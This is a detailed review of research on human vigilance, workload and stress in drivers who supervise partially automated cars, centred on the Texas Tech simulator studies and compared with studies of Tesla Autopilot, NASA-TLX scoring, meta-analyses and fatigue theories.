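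Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, explain that no formula can recover sensitivity, bias, lapse rate and guess rate from a yes-or-no task, because the task yields only two numbers, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Researchers can instead vary the signal's strength and plot how often people respond at each level. The curve's position reflects bias, its steepness reflects sensitivity, its upper end reflects lapses, and its lower end reflects guesses.

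McCarley and Yamani used this method with 99 young adults in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* and found that bias became more conservative, sensitivity fell and lapses became more frequent. Other results give less support for a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* reports that a large study by Luna and colleagues found a clear decline in A′, but that when another team reanalyzed the data with response curves, the results supported lapses instead. Gyles and colleagues conclude from such studies that shifts toward a more conservative bias account for most of the fall in detection.

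A curve of this kind cannot be plotted from the Texas Tech drives, because every dangerous car stuck out by the same 1.25 feet. A new version could have some cars stick out six inches and others three feet. If drivers late in the drive missed even the obvious cars, lapses would be the likely reason.

### Perfect scores

Each period had only eight or 16 dangerous cars, so drivers sometimes detected all of them. The bias measure B″D does not work when the hit rate (H) is 1, because it then equals −1 for any false-alarm rate above zero. A driver who detects every hazard and makes one false alarm therefore gets the most extreme possible score for bias toward "yes".

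The usual correction replaces a perfect score with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of signals. This gives 96.9 percent for 16 cars and 93.75 percent for eight. Greenlee and colleagues applied the 16-car value to everyone so that the correction would not create a difference between the fast and slow groups. But this makes slow-group drivers with perfect scores look more liberal than the eight-car value would. For example, a driver who caught all eight cars and had 5 percent false alarms gets a B″D of −0.24 (mildly liberal), whereas the eight-car value would give 0.12 (mildly conservative). The finding that the faster groups were more conservative may therefore be partly due to the correction.

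Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this type of correction biases measures of sensitivity, and they describe an alternative that adds half a response to every participant's hits and false alarms, and one trial to each total. This bias is less of a concern for the decline over time. Perfect hit rates in the Texas Tech data were presumably most common in the first ten minutes, when drivers detected the most hazards, so lowering those scores slightly would hide some of a later loss rather than create one. The small number of hazards makes each driver's score noisy, but the effect of response bias on A′ is a better reason to doubt the loss of sensitivity.

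### Compared with the classic decline

In the 2019 drive, most of the loss in hazard detection had occurred by the second ten-minute period. This timing is close to that of the laboratory tasks, where at least half of the loss comes within the first 15 minutes. Ten-minute periods are too long to show whether detection declined steadily from the start or, for example, stayed level for eight minutes and then dropped. Each period also contained few hazards, so the lack of reliable differences among the later periods is weak evidence that the decline had ended.

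The declines are also similar in size to those on classic vigilance tasks. Detection fell by 6 to 20 points within 40 minutes of simulated driving, compared with about 10 points over two hours on Mackworth's clock. If the drivers in the 2018 study started at the 80 or 90 percent that Greenlee described, their loss was larger than most of the classic ones. That study was the smaller of the two, so its estimate is probably less precise.

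A 1979 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, which *The vigilance decrement* describes in detail, is a good comparison for the pattern behind the decline. People listened for rare signals over three 15-minute blocks, at 15 or 30 sounds a minute, the same two rates as in the 2019 drive. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, while others had to remember the usual tone and listen for a slightly louder one. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions. Sensitivity fell only when people had to compare each sound with a remembered one at the faster rate.

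Hits and false alarms both fell among the Texas Tech drivers, as they did among Parasuraman's listeners, but the researchers found no significant evidence that sensitivity declined more at the faster rate. The drivers' task may not have depended on memory, since they could see the edge of the lane, and groups of 15 may have been too small to reveal a difference.

Later work found losses of sensitivity in a wider range of tasks. *The vigilance decrement* also summarizes an analysis by See and colleagues (1995), which pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found a decline in the great majority of them, averaging about 0.7 standard deviations. Many of those studies predate newer methods for separating sensitivity from lapses, so, as with the Texas Tech result, some of the measured decline may be due to lapses.

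## Whether monitoring lowers or raises workload

The Texas Tech drivers rated their work as hard, even though they only watched the road and occasionally pressed a button. Part of the appeal of automation is that it relieves the driver, who visibly has less to do when not steering or working the pedals.

These two facts conflict only if supervising is harder than manual driving, which the 2018 and 2019 experiments did not test. A driver may rate the workload of supervising as high and still find manual driving harder.

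### How the NASA-TLX works

The Texas Tech team measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and temporal demand (time pressure), along with their effort, frustration and performance. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, often in steps of five. Five of the scales run from "low" to "high", but the performance scale runs from "good" to "poor" (Hertzum, 2021), so a high score there means that people think they did badly.

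People disagree about what workload is. One person may mean time pressure and another frustration. Hart and Staveland therefore added a second step, in which people see the six scales in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times they choose a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight, and

overall workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) / 15.

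Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, as the Texas Tech team did in 2019. According to *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), this plain average can differ greatly from the weighted score in specific cases. Supervising a car is probably one of them, because physical demand makes up a sixth of the plain average even though the driver hardly moves. For example, if a supervising driver rates mental demand at 80, effort at 75, temporal demand at 70, frustration at 65, performance at 50 and physical demand at 20, the plain average is 60. With weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the same order, the weighted score is about 73.

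*The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions both methods. An average makes sense only if the step from 40 to 50 is as large as the step from 80 to 90, and if ten points of frustration equal ten points of effort. Neither can be taken for granted. Researchers also differ in how they draw the scales and round the answers, which *Design Matters* (2025) cautions may bias results. Small differences between scores from different laboratories therefore mean little.

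### The Texas Tech ratings

According to the summary of *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, drivers in the 2018 study rated sustained monitoring as demanding, and their workload was similar to that in traditional vigilance tasks. The 2019 follow-up compared each average rating with 50, the midpoint of the scale. The table gives this difference as Cohen's d, in standard deviations. The last column converts d into the share of drivers who would give a rating above 50 if the ratings followed a normal curve.

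| Scale | Distance above 50 (d) | Approximate share of drivers above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 1.29 | 90% |
| Effort | 0.83 | 80% |
| Temporal demand | 0.76 | 78% |
| Frustration | 0.63 | 74% |
| Performance | 0.03 (not significant) | 51% |
| Overall score | 0.64 | 74% |

The drivers rated physical demand below the midpoint and their own performance about halfway between good and poor. Neither rating is surprising, because they were sitting still and had received no feedback since the practice drive.

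Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton called these ratings "extremely high". That description fits the mental demand ratings better than it fits the overall scores. If the overall scores had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 points, a d of 0.64 would put their average at about 60 to 63, and about a quarter of the drivers would have scored below 50.

The researchers also described the ratings as typical of demanding vigilance tasks. However, harder versions of a task could produce higher ratings in earlier laboratory work, while in the simulator neither a faster stream of cars nor unpredictable sides significantly affected workload ratings, although both made drivers miss more hazards. The researchers thought the questionnaire was probably too insensitive to show the difference. They also raised the more worrying possibility that drivers do not notice when monitoring becomes harder, and so do not notice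 that they are getting worse at it.

There are more ordinary explanations too. Each driver tried only one version of the task and had nothing to compare it with. With only 30 drivers at each event rate and a standard deviation of 20 points, a true difference of ten points would have had only about an even chance of reaching statistical significance. So the harder drives may still have felt harder.

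### What the midpoint can show

An overall score of 50 is the midpoint of a scale from "low" to "high" and doesn't correspond to any particular amount of work, yet vigilance researchers commonly call a task difficult when its score exceeds 50.

In *Single mission workload and influencing factors in German prehospital emergency medicine*, a survey of 1,361 emergency missions, the overall workload score averaged 41. Mental demand averaged 53, but the overall score was pulled down by an average performance rating of 24, where a low number means people thought they had done well. The midpoint rule would class this work as not difficult, but people probably judge "high" workload against what they are used to. A student who expected only to sit in a self-driving car may find 40 minutes of constant checking very demanding, while an emergency doctor may compare a routine call with much worse ones.

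In a closer comparison, Mishler and Chen had participants watch a video of oncoming cars for 45 minutes. Overall workload averaged 8.40 for people who only watched, 8.35 for those who also answered occasional questions about the road, and 7.41 for those who answered general-knowledge questions instead. The differences were not significant. Mishler and Chen do not state the range of the scale, so readers have to infer its midpoint.

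A range of 0 to 100 is implausible, because an average of 8 would mean almost no workload, and the same people reported more distress after the task. A range of 0 to 10 would make the ratings extremely high, which does not fit the task, because pressing a space bar takes little physical effort. If people rated physical demand at 2 out of 10, the other five ratings would have to average 9.7 to give an overall score of 8.4. One of those five is performance, and people who caught about 95 percent of the hazards had little reason to rate themselves as almost completely unsuccessful.

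That leaves the common 21-step version. If Mishler and Chen numbered the steps from 0 to 20, the midpoint is 10 and their averages correspond to about 37 to 42 out of 100. If the numbering ran from 1 to 21, the midpoint is 11 and the averages correspond to about 32 to 37. Either way, the ratings were very probably below the midpoint.

This weakens the claim that monitoring an automated car is inherently high-workload. Mishler and Chen's participants watched slightly longer than the Texas Tech drivers, at a similar pace, and also missed more hazards over time, yet they rated their workload about 20 points lower. Their hazards were much easier to see, which may explain the gap, although easier hazards did not lower the Texas Tech drivers' ratings. People fighting drowsiness on a dull task may also report great effort because staying attentive is hard, even when the task itself demands little.

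### Compared with driving by hand

Because people interpret the midpoint differently, comparing supervision with manual driving is more informative, ideally in the same drivers. *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019) summarizes an influential early comparison, a 2014 review by Joost de Winter and colleagues. The review covered 32 studies, mostly in simulators, that had used the NASA-TLX or a similar rating of mental effort. Drivers rated workload on average 21 points lower on a 100-point scale with automation than without it. In the six conditions that resembled Level 2, the reduction was only 13.5 points.

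Stapel and colleagues then studied this question on Dutch highways in a Tesla Model S. Half of their 16 participants were Tesla owners who knew the Autopilot system, and the other half had never used driving automation. Each participant drove with and without Autopilot on the busy Amsterdam ring road and on a straight, quiet highway, where they usually ended up behind a truck. An instructor sat beside them, and the researchers repeatedly told them to stay attentive.

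The drivers rated their workload after each condition. For five minutes of each condition, they also did a side task called a detection response task, in which a tone sounded every three to five seconds and the driver pressed a button strapped to one finger. Researchers usually take slower responses as a sign of higher workload, on the reasoning that the main task is occupying more of the driver's attention. In the table, the ratings are unweighted NASA-TLX averages out of 100, and the response times are in milliseconds.

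| Condition | Owners' rating | Newcomers' rating | Owners' response time | Newcomers' response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road, Autopilot | 24 | 43 | 548 | 532 |
| Ring road, by hand | 48 | 43 | 491 | 460 |
| Quiet highway, Autopilot | 10 | 25 | 379 | 451 |
| Quiet highway, by hand | 32 | 30 | 386 | 420 |

Owners rated supervising about 23 points lower for workload than driving by hand, while newcomers rated the two about the same. Responses to the tone were 38 milliseconds slower on average with Autopilot, with no significant difference between owners and newcomers. Stapel and colleagues cite a standard figure of 52 milliseconds for the delay that ordinary manual driving adds to the same task. By that measure, supervising took noticeably more attention than driving by hand, although the owners felt that it took much less.

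With so few drivers, the size of either effect is uncertain. The owners also came from a Tesla forum, and Stapel and colleagues acknowledge that the owners' satisfaction with the car may have influenced their ratings. Every average in the table is below 50, even for driving by hand in heavy traffic, which is another reason not to attach much meaning to the midpoint.

Other road studies have found the opposite pattern in ratings. Stapel and colleagues describe one by Banks and Stanton in which drivers of a prototype rated workload at 42 percent with automation and 27 percent without it. Those drivers also had to make three lateral maneuvers and answer interview questions, and they reported problems with the automation's behavior, so some of the extra workload may have had little to do with watching the road.

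### What the pooled studies found

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, conducted a meta-analysis of 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared Level 2 with manual driving. They excluded studies that tested only Level 3. They point out that De Winter's review relied on ratings alone and dealt largely with cars less or more automated than Level 2. Some of the 41 studies measured only where drivers looked or whether they did other things. The workload results come from 47 comparisons in 26 separate samples, half of them on real roads.

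Vasta and Biondi expressed each difference in standard deviations so that they could combine ratings with heart rates and response times. In the table, a positive number means workload was higher in manual driving, and a negative number means it was higher when supervising. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure of workload | Pooled difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
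| All measures | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
| Ratings | 0.23 | −0.04 to 0.49 |
| Bodily measures, such as heart and brain activity | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.12 |
| Behavior, almost entirely response times | −0.13 | −0.24 to −0.02 |

The overall difference is close to zero, and its interval excludes even a small effect in either direction. Vasta and Biondi conclude that the two kinds of driving probably impose similar workloads. They also found signs of publication bias, with larger differences in the less precise studies. If small studies that found no difference were less likely to be published, the true differences may be even smaller.

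However, the overall figure averages measures that partly cancel out. The result depended significantly on the type of measure, with ratings leaning toward more workload in manual driving and response times toward more workload when supervising automation. An average near zero therefore doesn't show that nothing changed, unless both are noisy measures of the same quantity. The evidence for "no difference" is also much weaker for ratings alone. Their interval runs from almost no difference to a medium-sized reduction with automation, so it is quite possible that drivers find supervising less demanding.

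Driving on a road or in a simulator, average age and the share of women in the sample made no significant difference to the overall result. The workload ratings did depend on whether drivers had a second, unrelated task. In the five studies that gave them one during both manual and automated driving, they rated manual driving as clearly more work (0.58, interval 0.31 to 0.85). In the 12 studies without one, the difference was only 0.06 (interval −0.26 to 0.38). This makes sense, because steering while doing another task is harder than doing that task while the car steers. But a driver who only watches the road, as Level 2 requires, gets little of that relief.

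The meta-analysis also includes a later comparison from 2022 by the Texas Tech researchers. In a simulator, 26 drivers, about 19 years old on average, either supervised automated driving or drove by hand for 40 minutes. The groups' overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly, although those who drove by hand reported more physical demand. With so few drivers, the comparison could easily have missed a ten-point difference. Still, it does not support the idea that the high ratings in the earlier studies meant supervising is harder than driving.

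### Two readings of a slow response

The finding that supervising takes more attention than driving rests mostly on the detection response task. Researchers usually interpret slow responses as a sign that the main task leaves drivers little attention to spare. But drivers may also respond slowly because they are bored, drowsy or thinking about something else. In a 2018 study, Francesco Biondi, a co-author of the meta-analysis, and colleagues interpreted poorer responses during Level 2 driving as a sign of lower rather than higher workload.

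Stapel and colleagues gave several reasons for preferring the standard reading of their data. Their drivers did not report becoming sleepier with Autopilot. Each stretch of automated driving lasted only about ten minutes, and responses did not slow over time. The delay was also larger on the ring road (64 milliseconds) than on the quiet highway (13 milliseconds), whereas boredom should have slowed responses more on the quiet highway. This last argument is the most direct, but the difference between the roads fell just short of statistical significance. Drivers did respond about a quarter of a second more slowly when changing lanes on the ring road, as the standard reading predicts when demand increases.

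Studies of longer drives have produced different results. Vasta and Biondi describe a simulator experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which 48 people drove for an hour. Overall, those who supervised the automation responded as quickly as those who drove by hand, but after 40 minutes they became slower. Their brain activity also showed more alpha waves, which researchers have linked to both high workload and fatigue. In a road study of up to 160 minutes by Biondi and colleagues, responses also slowed more quickly with automation than without it. Gradual slowing would be expected if people were disengaging, but it could also mean that monitoring was wearing them out. In a 72-minute road study by McDonnell and colleagues, however, responses became faster over time with automation.

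So the standard interpretation is more convincing for a short drive in busy traffic, where the driver has plenty to check, than for the end of a long, quiet drive. A slow response during a simulated 40-minute vigil would be hard to interpret without other evidence, such as sleepiness ratings or eye movements.

### Why other measures don't settle it

Brain responses are similarly ambiguous. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *From Driver to Supervisor*, had 30 people use a prototype vehicle on a test track with manual driving, Level 2 automation and Level 3 automation. They heard a stream of beeps with an occasional unfamiliar sound, and did not have to respond to the sounds. About 300 milliseconds after an unexpected sound, the brain produces an electrical response called the P3a. A demanding task usually makes this response smaller, because less attention is left for the sound.

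The P3a was largest during manual driving. If a smaller P3a indicates higher workload, both levels of automation were more demanding than manual driving. That would be odd for Level 3, where people could stop watching the road. Figalová and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have withdrawn their attention from their surroundings. They cite an experiment in which experienced meditators had a smaller P3a while meditating, which is unlikely to have overloaded them. Earlier studies had found the opposite, with a smaller P3a in manual than in automated driving.

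Movement, speech and breathing also affect heart measures of workload. Stapel and colleagues found no effect of automation on heart rate or its variability, and no difference in either measure between the busy road and the quiet one. Drivers' ratings and response times did differ clearly between the two roads, so the heart measures were probably too noisy to detect a subtler effect of automation.

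Ratings ask people directly, but people can report only the effort they notice. Stapel and colleagues suspect that experienced owners underestimate how much attention supervising takes. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, question whether workload is a single thing, because ratings, bodily measures and performance so often disagree. If it isn't, automation may make a drive feel easier without freeing any of the driver's attention.

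### When automation does reduce workload

The claim that automation lowers workload is best supported for cars that monitor the road as well as steer. On a test track, Figalová and colleagues' participants gave similar NASA-TLX workload ratings to manual driving and Level 2, in which the car steers but the driver must watch the road. They gave lower ratings to Level 3, in which the driver no longer has to watch. This difference may also help explain why de Winter's review, which included many highly automated cars, found such a large reduction in workload.

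Level 2 automation lowers workload for some drivers in some conditions. Tesla owners felt a lower workload on ordinary highways, and drivers with a second task found it easier when the car steered. The 2022 simulator comparison also supports a reduction in physical demand. For drivers who only supervise, there is no good evidence that workload generally falls, and response times give modest evidence that supervising can leave them with less spare attention. The Texas Tech drivers' high workload ratings are consistent with these findings, since they show that a particular monitoring task felt hard but not that driving by hand would have felt easier.

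In Stapel and colleagues' experiment, Tesla owners on the ring road rated their workload half as high with Autopilot as without it, yet took 57 milliseconds longer to respond to a tone. This gap between ratings and response times may matter more for safety than either measure alone, because an owner who finds supervising easy may conclude that they can spare attention for a phone.

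## How stress and engagement change

A workload rating measures how hard a task felt, but not the state it left people in. Two people may both call an hour's work hard, though one finishes it absorbed and the other irritable and desperate to stop. The Texas Tech researchers measured drivers' states separately, using the Short Stress State Questionnaire (SSSQ) before and after the drive.

### What the SSSQ asks

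Helton published the SSSQ in 2004 as a 24-item version of the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire (DSSQ), whose 90 items take too long for many experiments. Both questionnaires measure distress, engagement and worry. Matthews, Campbell and colleagues identified these three dimensions in *Fundamental dimensions of subjective state in performance settings* by analyzing which moods, motives and thoughts vary together. People rate each SSSQ item from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The sample items below appear in *The Short Stress State Questionnaire in German (SSSQ-G)*, a validation study by Ringgold, Shields and colleagues.

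| Scale | What a high score means | Sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Irritation and low mood | "Annoyed", "Impatient", "Angry", "Sad" |
| Engagement | Energy, motivation and confidence | "Alert", "I want to succeed on the task", "I feel confident about my abilities" |
| Worry | Preoccupation with oneself | "I feel self-conscious", "I am worried about what other people think of me" |

"Distress" is too strong a word for what the eight distress items measure. None of them refers to fear or danger, so a student who is only annoyed at being stuck in a dark room will score high. The worry items are about making a bad impression, not about crashing.

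Because people arrive at a laboratory in different moods, researchers have them answer the same items before and after the task, changing only the tense ("I wanted to succeed on the task" is the version used afterwards), and subtract the first score from the second. This removes differences that existed at the start, but the result still includes the effects of everything that happened in between, such as the monitoring and an uncomfortable seat.

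Ringgold and colleagues gave their translation of the questionnaire to 213 people and found that its three scales did not fit the answers well. Six smaller scales fit well, with motivation separate from confidence. After a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of a stern panel, people's confidence fell sharply while their motivation barely changed. Earlier work on the English version supported three scales, but a fall in engagement is still ambiguous because a driver may have stopped trying, or may be trying as hard as ever but expecting to do badly.

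### After the Texas Tech drives

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* reports that drivers in the 2018 study found sustained monitoring distressing and had difficulty staying engaged. In the 2019 follow-up, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested the change in each of the four groups separately. This meant four tests per scale, so they required p < 0.0125 instead of the usual 0.05.

Distress rose significantly in all four groups, by more than 0.89 standard deviations of the individual drivers' changes (d) in each. If those changes were normally distributed, at least 81 percent of drivers in each group ended the drive more distressed than they began it. Engagement fell significantly in the two groups that met a car every two seconds (d above 1.32), but not in the two that met one every four seconds. Worry did not change significantly in any group, but d may have been as high as 0.68 in one,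 so a moderate change is possible.

Greenlee and colleagues compared the groups' changes directly and found no significant effect of event rate or predictability on either engagement or distress. Researchers need this direct comparison to find out whether groups differ. A significant fall in engagement with frequent cars and a nonsignificant one with infrequent cars does not show that only frequent cars wear down engagement. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes this kind of inference as very common but incorrect. With 15 drivers and a threshold of 0.0125, a change becomes significant at a d of about 0.74, so falls of 0.73 in one group and 0.75 in another would be practically identical, yet only the second would count as significant.

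Engagement almost certainly fell in the slow groups too. Their d was at least 0.57, which would have been significant at the usual 0.05 level. The average falls were probably closer together than 0.57 and 1.32 suggest, because d also depends on how much individual drivers vary. If drivers had varied equally in every group, the direct comparison would have been significant with effects this far apart, so the slow groups' changes were probably more varied. A real difference may still exist, since there were only 30 drivers at each event rate.

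Distress also rose and engagement fell in the classic vigilance tasks that Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews described. Both changes were larger in harder tasks, whereas harder simulated drives had no detectable effect on either.

### Active and passive fatigue

The Texas Tech drivers had a lot to inspect, but *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when an automated car leaves the driver with almost nothing to do. The study built on Desmond and Hancock's 2001 distinction between active fatigue, which comes from constant adjustments such as steering through heavy traffic, and passive fatigue, which comes from monitoring a system that rarely or never requires a response.

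In the first experiment, 108 students drove for 10, 30 or 50 minutes in a simulator under one of three conditions:

- Gusts of wind forced the driver to keep correcting the steering and speed (active fatigue).
- The car drove itself, and the driver watched two red diamonds at the top of the screen, one of which would turn into an arrow if the automation failed (passive fatigue). It never did.
- The driver drove normally, without gusts (the control condition).

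The road had curves, hills and oncoming traffic, and the researchers changed the scenery every ten minutes to limit boredom. Participants completed the DSSQ before and after the drive. A second experiment, with 168 students, used only the 10- and 30-minute drives. All of the students then completed the same four-minute manual drive, in which a parked van pulled out in front of them after about two and a half minutes.

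The table shows the drop in engagement in the first experiment, as an effect size (d) calculated from the published test statistics, and the average braking time in the second.

| Condition | Fall in engagement (d) | Time to brake for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Wind gusts | 0.4 | 1.16 seconds |
| Normal driving | 0.7 | 1.22 seconds |
| Automated driving | 1.6 | 1.38 seconds |

In the first experiment, engagement fell in all three conditions, but by far the most with automation. It was also lower after 50 minutes than after 10. Distress rose most with the wind gusts, and drivers of the automated car ended no more distressed than those who drove normally. The length of the drive had no significant effect on distress, so most of the rise apparently happened within the first ten minutes.

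The drivers of the automated car also rated their workload lowest and found the drive less of a challenge than normal driving. But they didn't report trying to avoid the task, or concentrating on it less than those who drove normally, so they seem to have lost interest without deciding to give up. According to Saxby and colleagues, who ran the study, classic vigilance tasks do make people focus less on the task and avoid it more.

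Most participants in the second experiment hit the van, including all 28 who had spent 30 minutes in the automated car. Drivers who had used automation braked 0.16 seconds later than those who had driven normally, long enough for a car at 60 miles an hour to travel another 14 feet. They also began steering later, after 1.02 seconds compared with 0.65 for the wind-gust group.

Everyone had been driving by hand for over two minutes when the van appeared, so this result concerns reactions after supervising, not during it. The automated group had also had much less practice with the simulator's pedals and wheel, which might account for some of the delay. Poor steering skill is an unlikely explanation, though, since this group kept a steadier position in the lane than the wind-gust group. Saxby and colleagues suggest that steadiness can be a sign of limited attention, because a driver who makes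 fewer corrections may also be less ready to react.

The second experiment provides weaker evidence about stress. Distress rose by a similar amount in all three conditions, but participants completed the questionnaire after the van had pulled out, and most had just crashed.

*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) reviews work that links passive fatigue with underload and active fatigue with overload. The Texas Tech drivers didn't fully match either type. Like Saxby and colleagues' automated group, they lost engagement while the car drove itself, but they also rated their workload as high, as people do under active fatigue. This is probably because they had to judge 15 or 30 cars a minute, while Saxby and colleagues' participants waited for an arrow that never appeared.

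The two questionnaires also differ slightly in how they treat confidence. The DSSQ counts low confidence as part of distress, whereas the SSSQ counts confidence as part of engagement. A driver who started to doubt their own performance would therefore score as more distressed on the DSSQ, which Saxby and colleagues used in Cincinnati, and as less engaged on the SSSQ, which was used at Texas Tech.

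### Nine drivers in a Tesla

The changes were milder in real traffic. In *Acclimatizing to automation* (Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), nine employees of a car company used Tesla's Autopilot on British motorways. All had advanced driver training and experience with driver assistance, but none had used Autopilot before. Each followed a lead car for about 32 minutes, took a break and drove back, with a safety driver in the passenger seat and an experimenter behind. On one of the two drives, they also had to press a button whenever they passed under a bridge.

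Participants completed the DSSQ at the start and after each drive. The changes below are in standard deviations of the starting scores, so they are not directly comparable with the d values above.

| Measure | First drive | Second drive |
|---|---|---|
| Change in engagement | −0.78 | −0.32 |
| Change in distress | +0.38 | −0.34 |
| Change in worry | −0.44 | −0.48 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 71.1 | 66.4 |
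| Variation between heartbeats (milliseconds) | 48.5 | 52.8 |

The researchers reported no significance tests because the group was small. One driver accounts for most of the average rise in distress on the first drive. Without that person, the average change is about +0.1. But all nine drivers reported less distress after the second drive than after the first, and eight had a lower heart rate on the second drive. Variation between heartbeats increased in seven, which usually indicates lower workload.

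Heikoop and colleagues concluded that the drivers were getting used to the car and the experiment. A falling heart rate could also mean that they were getting drowsy, and in another Tesla study Biondi, Lohani and colleagues (2018) found lower bodily activation with Autopilot than without it. But engagement partly recovered on the second drive, which fits growing comfort better than growing boredom. The drivers answered the first questionnaire before driving an unfamiliar car while wearing chest electrodes, so if they were nervous, some of the later fall in distress was relief.

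Looking for bridges made little difference to how the drivers felt. They detected 88 percent of the bridges and rated their workload at 19 out of 100 with the task and 18 without it. Averaging the individual results by task gives a change in distress of +0.2 with bridge-spotting and −0.1 without it, but the gap disappears without the same unusually distressed driver.

Looking for bridges may have raised heart rate slightly. Between the first and second drives, heart rate fell by eight beats a minute among the four people who looked for bridges first and by two among the five who did so second, which is consistent with the task adding about three beats a minute. However, the four who looked for bridges first also had much higher heart rates to begin with and drove in the afternoon instead of the morning.

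Before the road study, the same researchers had run two simulator experiments on platooning, in which automated cars follow one another very closely. The gaps can be as short as 0.3 seconds, less than a person's reaction time (Heikoop, 2017, *Driver Psychology during Automated Platooning*). In one experiment, 22 people rode in a simulated platoon for three 40-minute sessions, with no detection task, an optional one or a compulsory one, in which the targets were red cars. The compulsory task made the ride more mentally demanding, and heart rate fell over the session, as it later did on the road. The other experiment had 33 participants and added a memory task and thinking aloud. Participants in both experiments reported more distress and worry, and less engagement, than the Tesla drivers.

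### Automation, detection or a dull session

All the Texas Tech drivers in 2018 and 2019 supervised an automated car, looked for hazards and sat in a dark room for 40 minutes, so these effects cannot be separated using their before-and-after scores. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* recommends treating conclusions as tentative when a study's design cannot distinguish the effect of an intervention from the effect of time.

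Automation probably accounts for part of the loss of engagement. Besides Saxby and colleagues' result, *Underload on the Road* describes an experiment in which engagement fell significantly more when drivers used automation than when they didn't. But engagement also falls when people drive manually in a simulator. In *Mind the road*, people completed the SSSQ after both kinds of simulated drive. Engagement dropped from a baseline of 3.61 on the five-point scale to 3.03 after partly automated driving and 3.23 after manual driving, so the drop after manual driving was about two thirds as large. Participants also became sleepier after both drives, and the increase did not differ significantly between them.

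The evidence that automation is responsible is weaker for distress. Saxby and colleagues found that distress rose as much in normal driving as in automated driving, and most when drivers had to steer against the wind. This suggests that demanding work or an unpleasant session raises distress, with or without automation. The instruction to keep detecting hazards may have made the Texas Tech drive demanding. Mishler and Chen's participants, who had a similar task, also became more distressed. The bridge task on British motorways had no clear effect on distress, but pressing a button under a bridge is much easier than judging the position of a car that vanishes after a third of a second.

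The setting may matter just as much. The Texas Tech students took part for course credit, in a session of unknown length. Heikoop and colleagues' participants were professionals trying out a new car in real traffic. In total, they changed lanes 67 times and took over from Autopilot 13 times. They had more to do than the students and probably more reason to enjoy the drive, so their low distress doesn't show that an ordinary owner would stay calm on a long commute.

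The study has no comparison group that sits through the same foggy, automated 40-minute drive with no instruction to look for anything. If those drivers also finished annoyed and impatient, the search for hazards could not be the main cause of the distress.

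## Why detection declines: too much demand or too little to do

Exhaustion or boredom could explain why a driver misses hazards and finishes a drive annoyed and disengaged. The difference matters in practice because an overloaded driver needs less to do, while an underloaded driver needs more. In 2019 the Texas Tech researchers concluded that overload was the root cause of the decline they had measured, but other experiments on automated driving partly support underload.

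### The overload account

On this account, paying attention draws on a limited supply of mental resources. Checking each event uses up some of the supply, and in a vigilance task the events come too steadily for the observer to recover. As the supply shrinks, the observer checks events less thoroughly and misses more critical signals. Continuing with too few resources is also a strain, which would explain why people report high workload and distress.

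Suppose a driver starts with 400 units of attention, uses one unit on each stopped car and recovers ten units a minute. At 15 cars a minute, the net loss is five units a minute, and half the supply is left after 40 minutes. At 30 cars a minute, the net loss is 20 units a minute, and the supply runs out after 20 minutes. Because doubling the event rate quadruples the net loss, the overload account predicts that detection falls more steeply when the task is harder, as well as being lower on average.

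Resource theorists disagree about whether people have one general supply of attention or several. If seeing and hearing draw on separate supplies, a driver could answer a spoken question and still watch the road almost as well. If there is only one supply, any second task would leave less attention for the first.

Resource theorists also need to say what the resource is. Fraulini and colleagues, who defend the theory, point to blood flow in the brain, which speeds up when people begin a vigilance task and then slows as they continue. It slows more in tasks where people must compare each event with one they remember. This fits a resource that runs down, but blood flow would presumably also slow in someone who had stopped trying.

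*A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls resource depletion theory "at best a qualitative and vague model". That seems fair. The theory doesn't specify how much of a person's resources checking a parked car uses or how quickly those resources recover, so the numbers in the example above are invented. It can predict which of two tasks should produce the steeper decline, but not how steep either will be.

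### The underload accounts

The oldest underload account concerns arousal, the body's general level of wakefulness. Rare signals and a monotonous scene provide little stimulation, so arousal falls, and a drowsy observer responds slowly or not at all. Mishler and Chen cite a study by Pattyn and colleagues in which heart rate, breathing and performance all declined during a vigilance task.

The mindlessness account, which Robertson, Manly and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, holds that detection declines because drivers slip into watching by routine. Nothing on an empty road prompts drivers to keep paying attention, so they have to control their attention without outside cues. That control weakens when signals are rare, even in drivers who aren't drowsy. A driver may then be looking at the lane when a ladder appears and not notice it.

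In the mind-wandering account, the driver's attention has also shifted to something else, such as an argument at work. The driver may be wide awake and thinking hard, but not about the road.

Attention may also shrink when a task is easy, as Young and Stanton proposed. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) tested this idea with 20 young adults in a simulator. They drove six stretches of five to six minutes each, three by hand and three with partial automation, at different speeds. A tone sounded every second, and they pressed a button when it was high-pitched, which was one time in five. With automation, they rated the drive as less mentally demanding, and their brains responded less strongly to the high tones.

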